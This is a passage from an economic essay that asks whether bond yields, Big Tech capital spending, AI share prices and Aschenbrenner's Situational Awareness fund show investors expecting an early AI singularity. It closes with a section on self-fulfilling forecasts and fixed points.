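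The small sample is a bigger worry. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The result holds without that date, or without any other single date. Removing any two or three dates doesn't change its direction, but removing some combinations makes it statistically insignificant.

### Less growth, less danger or safer debt

Taken at face value, the standard formula gives a strange explanation for the fall. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered long-term real rates, those for lending that starts ten years from now, by about 0.098 percentage points. In the formula, *r* = ρ + *h* + γμ − ½γ²σ², there are three ways to get this:

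- The yearly chance of an extreme outcome, *h*, falls by 0.098 percentage points. Here *h* covers any event after which money stops mattering, whether extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs to buy anything.
- Expected yearly growth of consumption, μ, falls by 0.049 points. The study sets γ at 2, so this also lowers the rate by 0.098.
- Uncertainty about growth, σ, rises. In the study's model this would lower rates more for lending further in the future, and the data show no clear sign of that.

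So investors who saw AI improve faster than expected would have concluded that growth would be slower, or that both doom and abundance were less likely than they had thought. This could happen if each new model reassured people about the dangers more than it excited them about growth. But the implied changes are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, they add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, almost three quarters of the 2% at which American incomes have historically grown, or a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would need to have put that probability at nearly 3% before ChatGPT, unless other news kept pushing it back up.

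Andrews and Farboodi don't insist on either figure, and they describe their model's assumptions as implausible, especially that markets are complete, meaning everyone can trade every risk. The model also assumes that growth from AI is independent of when an extreme outcome occurs, although more powerful AI would presumably bring that outcome sooner.

A lower chance of an extreme outcome explains at most part of the rise in bond prices. If money stops mattering before 2045, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that both pay out in 2045 become equally worthless, so a change in the chance of that happening should move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years and above, probably because investors also came to expect lower inflation.

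Maresca's model can explain a rise in bond prices if the people who buy bonds expect others to get the gains from AI. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that faster growth makes US government debt safer. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while much of government spending depends on how many people are old. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions and health care. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

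By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. (Elsewhere they give a fall in yields of 1.01 points for the same case.) Around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. Using the 0.7-point estimate, an increase of only about 0.013 points in expected yearly growth per release would explain that fall. This change in expectations is much more believable than the ones above, and it has the sign one would expect from good news about AI.

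The main political risk to this argument is that Congress might give away the extra revenue, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Some market evidence also counts against the argument. Investors can insure against a US government default by buying a *credit default swap*, and the price of this insurance should fall if AI news makes the debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year swaps, although five-year bond yields did fall. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell. The gap between these and government yields should have widened if only government debt had become safer, but it did not. The company bond evidence is weaker, since good news about AI could also make companies safer.

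The premise that investors worry about the government's finances is easier to defend. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that the extra amount investors will pay for the safety of US debt has shrunk.

### Open models and shorter windows

Nearly all the models in this research are *closed*, meaning that the company keeps the model's weights (its internal numbers) secret. Anyone can download and modify an *open-weight* model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated an earlier version of the study with 24 closed models and 23 open ones from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Over the short window, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. When the two groups were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

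The earlier version of the study implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, a large drop when yields averaged about 4.25%. If releases of open models raise yields, the total effect may be small.

This also makes it less likely that investors are reacting to AI's abilities, which are similar in the two groups. Björkegren found that the market response did not differ meaningfully with a model's performance, its distance from the best model at the time or its country of origin. Nor did it differ with whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later, which is awkward for Andrews and Farboodi. Investors may care about who will profit. If closed models mainly enrich their owners while open ones spread the gains more widely, Maresca's work would lead us to expect roughly these opposite movements. But in some of Björkegren's tests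 the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, and the difference between the two groups is the more reliable finding. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own data, the main pattern remained but was less statistically significant.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), two bond market specialists, use a much shorter window in their Brookings paper *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* They count only the day before a release, the day itself and the day after. They object that a window of 31 or 61 trading days picks up a lot of unrelated news, and that investors have a strong financial incentive to react quickly. Andrews and Farboodi did adjust for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, but such adjustments can't account for all unrelated news.

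The paper is about the *natural real rate*, usually written r\*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Nobody can observe it directly, so the paper uses four estimates based on bond prices. Each estimates the short-term real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return they want for tying up their money. From their lowest points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, the estimates rose by between 0.96 and 1.47 percentage points. The table shows how much of the change came within three-day windows around different kinds of news.

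| Kind of news | Change in the natural real rate within the windows |
| --- | --- |
| Releases of AI models (26 dates) | −0.23 to −0.35 points |
| Government budgets and elections (52 dates) | +0.17 to +0.34 points |
| Federal Reserve meetings | −0.06 to −0.39 points |

AI news therefore seems to have lowered the natural rate slightly while something else raised it. The fall is statistically significant for three of the four estimates, though for two of them only at the 10% level. Budget news explains about a fifth of the overall rise, and the authors call the remainder a puzzle. Because real rates have also risen in many other countries, the authors suggest looking for global causes, such as weaker trade and financial ties between countries.

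The short windows also weaken the safer-debt explanation. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect yields to fall because of lower inflation, a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds and a stronger preference for safe assets. The four estimates try to measure something else, the expected real short-term rate, which also fell.

The 10-year TIPS yield fell by almost one percentage point over the 75 trading days in the AI windows and rose by about 2.6 points over the other 1,356. The fall averages about 0.04 points per release, so either investors need weeks to absorb the news or much of the larger decline in the long windows has nothing to do with AI. Christensen and Rudebusch's study shares most of its release dates with Andrews and Farboodi's, so it is more a check on their method than an independent test.

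### Real yields in late 2026

The 10-year real yield in the United States was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Vizer calculates that the nominal 10-year yield rose by 0.9 points over the past year, entirely because the real yield rose. In September, the economist Menzie Chinn had also attributed most of the rise since February to real yields, in *Is It Real?* (2026). The 30-year real yield passed 3% in August, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

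These rates are high by recent standards, but they imply only a modest change in belief. The previous section's middle estimate, which assumed a 30-year rate of 1.75% without AI, gave a 26% chance of a transition within 30 years. A yield of 3% raises that to 31%.

Some commentators think bond investors expect AI to speed up growth. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank takes this view in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026). *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) reports that, by one measure, stronger growth expectations are the main cause of the rise in yields. *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) points out that incomes and spending in the United States are growing by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation, so a yield of around 5% is still low. Klein's explanation requires only that the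 economy has recovered from two weak decades. Even the productivity boom Manoukian describes could be far smaller than a singularity.

Chinn questions the link between growth and real rates in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026). The post responds to an article by Stephen Miran, a former Federal Reserve governor, with a chart from a 2016 study that suggests high real rates are not a reliable sign of rapid growth. Chow and colleagues would reply that older studies measured real rates badly.

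Other commentators blame borrowing for the rise in yields. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) links it to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace they would sell about $350 billion in a year, less than a fifth of the $1.9 trillion federal deficit. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) points out that AI companies may also affect long-term rates less visibly, for example by swapping floating-rate loans for fixed payments. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that the effect is strongest when investors see AI companies' bonds as close substitutes for government bonds, and that investors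 are starting to see the companies' bonds as riskier.

In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) tested whether AI companies' borrowing had pushed bond yields up. He looked at a fall in AI shares in early November, when investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. The prospect of less borrowing should have lowered yields if borrowing had raised them. Brooks found almost no change and concluded that government deficits had raised yields instead. But three weeks earlier, an AI scare had coincided with a one-day drop of 0.09 percentage points in the 10-year yield, despite inflation reports that would normally have raised it (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). A day or a week of trading is too little to settle the question.

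EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) summarises an analysis by the housing economist Tom Lawler that also challenges Brooks's view. Three models attribute much of this year's rise in Treasury yields to higher expected short-term rates. If investors were mainly afraid of government debt, they would demand a larger reward for holding long-term bonds, and the models disagree about how much that reward has changed. Lawler's finding fits more easily with expectations of strong growth, heavy investment or a stricter Federal Reserve. It doesn't show which of these is responsible, and a singularity is only one of many reasons to expect any of them.

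### How far bonds can test belief in an early date

Studies of how markets react to AI releases measure changes in investors' beliefs, not how likely they think a singularity is. An investor who put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 40% before GPT-5's release could have reacted the same way as one who put it at 1%. If everyone had correctly predicted how good the model would be, prices would not have moved.

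The level of yields is more informative, especially on shorter bonds. The previous section's rule for a payment that may become worthless works for any maturity if one replaces the 30 with the bond's maturity in years, so the same chance of a transition by the end of 2030 affects a 10-year yield three times as much as a 30-year one. The table applies this to a 10-year bond. Its last column shows a milder case, in which money keeps its value but growth is 10% instead of 2% from 2031 onward, with γ at 1.

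| Chance of a transition by the end of 2030 | Added to the 10-year real yield if money stops mattering | Added if growth rises to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 45% | 6.0 points | 1.9 points |

The 10-year real yield is 2.9%. A 25% chance that extinction or complete abundance will make money stop mattering by the end of 2030 would account for all of it. A 45% chance would imply a yield of about −3% without AI, which is very hard to believe. So if the standard formula is roughly right, bond investors as a group do not put the chance anywhere near 45%. They could still see a 45% chance of a boom with 10% growth, because that would imply a yield of 1% without AI, which is ordinary. And if Maresca's second model is right, expecting a boom could lower yields, so yields would set no upper limit on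 how likely investors think a boom is.

Individual investors may be much more confident than investors as a whole. Someone who expects an AI boom by 2030 can sell all their government bonds, but after that they can push yields up further only by borrowing.

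## What spending on AI and the price of AI stocks reveal about belief

An investor who expects AI to transform the economy soon can do more than sell bonds. Companies can build data centres, and funds and households can buy shares in those companies. Both kinds of spending have reached enormous sums, but not every dollar can be counted as evidence of belief in an early singularity, because people make the same purchase for at least four reasons.

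| Motive | Why the buyer pays | What would stop the buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the transition | AI capital will be worth far more after a singularity-style transition | Signs that the date is distant |
| Belief in ordinary profits | Customers will pay well for AI services | Weak sales |
| Fear of being left behind | A rival with better AI could take the buyer's existing customers | Rivals cutting back |
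| Insurance | AI shares should do best if AI destroys the buyer's other income | Another source of protection, such as government support |

Fear of rivals is mainly a motive for companies that build AI, while insurance is mainly a motive for people who buy shares. One buyer can have several motives.

### What five companies spend

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work out what companies must believe for their spending on AI to make sense. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. They add up the capital spending (on equipment and buildings) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

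| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

The 2026 total has grown since the paper came out in June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the plans of the four companies other than Oracle at $720–740 billion in late October, up from $690 billion in the paper. Adding the paper's $65 billion for Oracle gives about $795 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion, but it includes SpaceX instead of Oracle. The original five have also committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now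 committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Fitzgerald's four companies are giving up a lot of cash to spend on AI. Their combined *free cash flow*, the cash their operations bring in minus their capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. The managers must therefore believe the spending will bring some benefit, but their shareholders are less sure. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending.

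Most AI spending goes to equipment that has a short useful life. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. A server bought today therefore has to pay for itself by about 2032. Someone who expects a singularity in 2045 has no reason to buy chips for it now, so the spending is evidence only of what buyers believe about the next several years.

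### From spending to a 2.7-fold rise in productivity

Wachter and Wachter turn the spending into a belief about productivity in four steps:

1. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. If a quarter of it wears out each year, the companies owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.
2. They assume that companies keep buying equipment until the last dollar is expected just to break even. With a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, that dollar has to bring in 40 cents a year. Output in the model is *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3), where *z* is productivity and *K* is capital. The amount of capital that meets the break-even rule is then proportional to *z*, so if productivity rises *m*-fold, companies want *m* times as much capital.
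3. They treat the rise in productivity as a single jump before 2024. In the first year the companies replace $155 billion of old equipment and add 620 × (*m* − 1) of new capital. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. The total over four years is 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75).
4. They set this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027, which gives *m* = 2.69.

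The companies' capital would grow about 2.7-fold, from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion, and more than half of the spending would only replace worn-out equipment. This growth applies only to the AI sector, which the paper puts at about 3% of the economy before the boom.

With the newer 2026 figure of $795 billion, the estimate stays at 2.7. Other assumptions change it more. If equipment wears out at 15% a year instead of 25%, the estimate falls to 2.2. If the jump in capital comes near the end of the four years, as the actual pattern of spending suggests, it rises to between 3.4 and 5.0, according to slides that Wachter and Wachter released in May. The slides describe the estimate as a lower bound on what managers must believe if they expect at least to break even, and as an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic.

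The slides include the caveat that companies might be buying capital either because productivity has already risen or because they see some chance that it will rise enormously. To quantify such a rise, Wachter and Wachter's paper uses the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They translate it into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which would multiply the AI sector's 2027 output by about 22.

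In the model, a chance *p* of an *m*-fold rise in productivity in the coming year multiplies the capital that companies want by (1 − *p* + *p* × *m*^(2/3))^(3/2). For a 22-fold rise, a 14% chance is enough to bring this multiplier to 2.69. So companies would want the same capital if productivity had already risen 2.7-fold, or if it had not risen at all and managers saw a 14% chance of Amodei's vision next year. The spending data therefore can't distinguish a belief in ordinary profits from something close to a belief in the singularity.

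### Two coin flips

In the second half of the model, Wachter and Wachter assume that in both 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom the following year, which gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra booms | Chance | AI-sector productivity, compared with 2022 | AI share of output | Extra GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5.4% |
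| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58.2% |

The extra GDP comes entirely from the AI sector, because the model leaves out any productivity gains AI brings to other industries. In the moderate scenario, a sector that made up 3.1% of output grows to 2.7 times its size, which adds about 5% to GDP.

The paper's abstract gives 58 points as the growth AI could add by 2030 in the singularity scenario, but the introduction's figure of about 40 is the better one for that year. The 58 comes from a table that assumes companies have already built all the capital they want, which would happen only some years later. In the year-by-year version of the model, each year companies close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. If the last boom arrives in 2030, they want about 21 times as much capital as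 they had in 2022 but have only about seven times as much. The AI sector then produces about 14 times what it did before the first boom, and GDP is about 40% higher. By the same rule, the gain would be about 52% in 2032.

Wachter and Wachter chose a yearly chance of 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the 25% in the table is not the companies' own estimate of the chance of a singularity. As Jessica Wachter put it in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip". The choice is not based on the spending from 2024 to 2027, because companies in the model do not anticipate the coin flips. With a yearly chance of 30% instead, the singularity scenario has a 9% chance and the moderate one 49%.

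The scenario also lacks the feedback that defines a singularity-style transition, because booms arrive at random and better AI does not make the next one more likely. After 2030 the yearly chance of a boom drops to 4%, and the AI sector's expected growth settles at about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter get the 4% from share prices, by working out how fast dividends must grow to justify those prices. This method probably overstates the chance, because companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

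In the model, heavy investment in AI can coexist with modest real bond yields. Even if AI grew to be the whole economy, the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point at a typical level of risk aversion, because uncertainty about the next boom encourages precautionary saving. The equity premium would rise by about 3 percentage points.

### Whether companies invest only when they expect to break even

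The 2.7 figure depends on the assumption that companies do not knowingly waste money. When someone on the Capitol Forum call asked for evidence, Jessica Wachter agreed that this was an assumption and said the largest companies had allocated capital quite successfully over the past 20 years.

Fear of rivals can make spending overstate the productivity gains that companies expect, even if every manager is rational. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will earn $80 billion, but without it the company would lose $50 billion of its existing business to a competitor. The company should build, because it would lose $20 billion by building and $50 billion by doing nothing. An economist who applied the break-even rule would conclude that the data centre must produce at least $100 billion of new value, but it produces only $80 billion.

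Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies invest too much in total when the winner of a research race takes the whole market. To account for this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. These numbers are still large, but the recalculation doesn't remove the problem, because a company could expect to double its sales by taking customers from the others, without any improvement in the technology.

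Managers could also be wrong, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Jessica Wachter points out that people now use all that cable. Unused AI chips would be less useful later because they become obsolete within a few years, although the buildings and power connections would last. The model's estimate of the productivity gain could instead be too low, because a company that wanted to keep prices high would build less than the break-even rule implies.

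The companies' statements support the view that they are investing for ordinary profits. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years at that rate would roughly double the cloud business's revenue, which is about the growth the model requires from Amazon as a whole. Microsoft's cloud revenue rose 48% in a year, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' reports to investors and found none for Amazon or Google. That is weak evidence about private beliefs, since a chief executive who expects a singularity may not want to explain it to shareholders who are already nervous.

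The spending is therefore good evidence that managers expect demand for AI to grow several-fold within a few years, but it is weak evidence that they expect a singularity. Their forecast of demand can be checked against earnings. Under the moderate scenario, the sector's capital has to earn about $680 billion a year before depreciation, up from $240 billion before the boom, which Jessica Wachter says should happen by 2030. If it does, the investment will have paid off without a singularity.

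### AI stocks as insurance

Someone who dreads AI may still want to own shares in data centres, a motive that Chen (2026) models in *Hedging the Singularity*. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the body of the paper, including the proofs and calculations, from an outline and a set of tests that Chen supplied.

Chen's preface reports an error in the paper's Proposition 3, which says that people who can't insure themselves against AI may want to block it even if it would make society richer overall. The proposition is wrong as written but holds if the risk of extinction is left out. The agents meant to find mistakes missed this one. The share price calculation does not depend on the proposition.

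In that calculation, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends therefore grow 3.2-fold, while those of other companies grow only 1.2-fold.

At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to this poorer household as it was before the singularity. The AI dividend is then worth about ten times (3.2 × 3.2) as much to the household as today's, and the other dividend about four times as much. A 1% chance of a dividend worth ten times as much adds about 10% to what the household will pay for next year's dividend, and similar chances in later years raise the share price further. The table gives the resulting *price-dividend ratio*, the price of a share divided by a year's dividends.

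| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks | AI stocks relative to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With a 1% yearly chance, the ratio for AI stocks is thus twice that for other stocks, and nearly three times what it would be without the risk. Almost all of the gap between AI stocks and others comes from the insurance motive. If the household's consumption rose in line with the economy, AI stocks would be only about 4% more expensive than others.

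A 1% yearly chance of a singularity adds up to about 4% by the end of 2030. Investors who think an early singularity very unlikely could therefore still pay high prices for AI stocks as insurance, because they fear what it would do to them. Extinction risk lowers the premium they would pay, because the insurance is worthless if they die.

The premium also depends on incomplete markets. Founders and early investors own much of the AI industry, and some of the companies that will matter most may not exist yet, so households can't buy enough protection. If that is right, the premium should shrink as private AI companies sell shares to the public.

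Chen's model assumes the household's loss is the same however many AI shares it owns. A real household with most of its savings in AI stocks might gain overall. The evidence from stock prices is also weak. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that reflects higher profits, and any of the four motives could explain the rest. A better test would check whether people whose jobs are exposed to AI buy more AI shares than people with similar savings and safer jobs.

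Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion about risk. In their model an AI boom makes shareholders richer, so AI shares pay most when their owners least need the money, and investors demand a higher return for holding them. The two papers differ on whether the person who sets the price expects to gain or lose from AI, as do Maresca's two models of interest rates.

### A fund built on an early date

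Few investors have bet as much money on AGI arriving soon as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI could arrive far sooner than most people expected, and founded an investment fund of the same name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that the fund started with about $225 million and bought shares in data centre operators, memory chip makers and power suppliers. By one measure it returned 439%.

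In July 2026 AI infrastructure shares fell sharply, and the fund lost about two-thirds of its value in a month. It was reportedly leveraged four to one. If that means it held $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 17% fall in the shares loses about two-thirds of that money, and a 25% fall loses all of it. The fund had to sell most of its public investments to the financial firm Citadel at a discount to repay its lenders.

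By 19 November the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. About half of that is an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner is discussing a relaunch that would include borrowing again.

The fund has also returned to public markets. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of stock in the data centre company SharonAI, whose share price fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November. Outsiders don't know whether the fund kept its shares, but if it kept all of them, it lost about $275 million, less than 3% of its assets.

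The fund's size is a poor guide to its returns. A gain of 439% would turn $225 million into about $1.2 billion, but reports put the fund's peak at between $20 billion and $45 billion, so most of the growth must have come from new investors or borrowed money. If the 439% covers the whole period up to July, someone who invested at the start would still be about 80% ahead after losing two-thirds. Someone who bet on the same forecast of AGI by joining in June would have lost two-thirds of their money.

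The gains confirm that demand for chips, power and data centres grew faster than other investors had expected. But that would also have happened if AI were only a very profitable technology. Suppose a gain this large had a 30% chance if a singularity is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it is not. Someone who had put the chance of a singularity at 20% should raise it to only 27%. Even that increase is too large, because people hear about the funds that made huge gains and not about the many that made similar bets and failed.

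The fund's July loss is also weak evidence against an early singularity, since AI went on to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics that autumn. Stanciuc blames the fund's risk management rather than its thesis, but the two are hard to separate. Investors who are confident that AI will transform the economy within three years have a strong reason to borrow, and once they have borrowed, a bad month can ruin them even if their forecast is right.

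Anthropic is planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would probably give the fund another large gain. Investors could justify that price by expecting Anthropic to become an extremely profitable software company, whether or not they expect a singularity.

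## When optimism helps to bring about what it predicts

The higher a company's valuation, the less of itself it has to sell to raise money for expansion. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic could raise $50 billion for chips by selling less than 4% of itself, but at a tenth of that valuation it would have to sell more than a third. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy can therefore help to pay for the transformation, and their forecast may come true partly because they acted on it.

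### What makes a belief self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet.

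A correct belief is self-fulfilling if the outcome would have been less likely had fewer people believed in it. The belief that a comet will return can be popular and correct, but it has no effect on the comet. Likewise, if AI would have improved just as fast with sceptical investors, the optimists were right about its progress but their optimism didn't help to cause it.

Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false. Forecasts of AI are usually probabilities, so a broader definition is more useful. A *self-fulfilling belief* becomes true, or more likely to be true, because people act on it. A *self-defeating forecast* becomes less likely to come true for the same reason. Merton mentions these forecasts in a footnote as "suicidal" prophecies. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road,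 which drivers then fill. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) gives other names for the idea, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

Merton also warned of a "reign of error", in which the person who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that they were right. Someone who forecast a singularity by 2030 could make the same claim if one arrived. Nobody could tell from the arrival alone whether the forecaster had understood the technology or had helped to raise the money for it.

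### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that some forecasts can still be correct after people react to them. They distinguished a private forecast, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people can act on.

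Suppose the price of wheat at harvest is $9 a bushel minus half the price farmers expected when they planted, because farmers who expect a higher price plant more. If they expect $4, the price will be $7, and a forecaster who keeps quiet can predict this correctly. But if the forecaster publishes $7 and the farmers believe it, they plant more and the price falls to $5.50. A public forecast of $6 comes true if they believe it, since 9 − 3 = 6. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

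Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a fixed point, a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it, exists whenever the outcome has a limited range and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. For a probability, a square graph is enough to prove this, with the forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting true chance up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of true chances can't start below the diagonal, because no chance is below 0%, and it can't end above it, because no chance exceeds 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. In the same year, Herbert Simon used this argument for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

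The proof doesn't help anyone find the right forecast. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, including how many will believe it. If only half the wheat farmers believe it and the rest still expect $4, the correct public forecast is $6.40 instead of $6.

There may also be no fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, there may be no correct public forecast unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), other critics object that people's reactions are rarely smooth. For example, investors may ignore a technology for years and then all rush in at once.

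### An example with two correct forecasts

Suppose investors fund AI heavily if they put the chance of a singularity-style transition within ten years at 30% or more, and invest little otherwise. Heavy funding raises the true chance from 10% to 40%. The table assumes that investors believe whatever forecast they read.

| Published forecast | What investors do | True chance | Forecast was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
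| 10% | Stay cautious | 10% | Correct |
| 20% | Stay cautious | 10% | Too high |
| 30% | Fund heavily | 40% | Too low |
| 40% | Fund heavily | 40% | Correct |
| 95% | Fund heavily | 40% | Too high |

One forecaster could give the transition a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and another 40%, and each would be right if people believed that forecast. A forecast of 95% would be wrong even if people believed it, because the resulting investment would raise the true chance only to 40%.

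If the transition did arrive, the optimists could claim much of the credit. Assuming that heavy funding never prevents a transition that would have happened under cautious investment, 10 of the 40 arrivals would have happened anyway and the other 30 depended on the extra money. But optimism can raise the odds only up to a limit set by the technology, which also determines which beliefs can last.

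| True chance with caution | True chance with heavy funding | Forecasts that confirm themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40% | 10% and 40% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% only |
| 35% | 60% | 60% only |

Belief decides the outcome only in the first row. If heavy funding could raise the chance only to 25%, investors who learned this would stop paying, because they require at least 30%. If the chance were already 35% when investors were cautious, accurate forecasts would soon persuade them to invest.

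The example also depends on all investors reacting at 30%. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the true chance rose in proportion to the share of investors who fund heavily, a forecast of *p* would produce a true chance of 10% + 0.3*p*. The only correct forecast would then be about 14%. When reactions are smooth, two stable fixed points can exist only if, somewhere between them, a one-percentage-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by more than one point, which is a demanding condition for a technology this difficult.

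Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of how much extra spending can speed up progress. If research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both keep tripling every year, a lasting one-off doubling of effort would eventually make algorithms about twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At the current pace, that is a lead of less than eight months. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, bringing every date forward by eight months raises the chance of arrival within ten years only from 65% to 67%.

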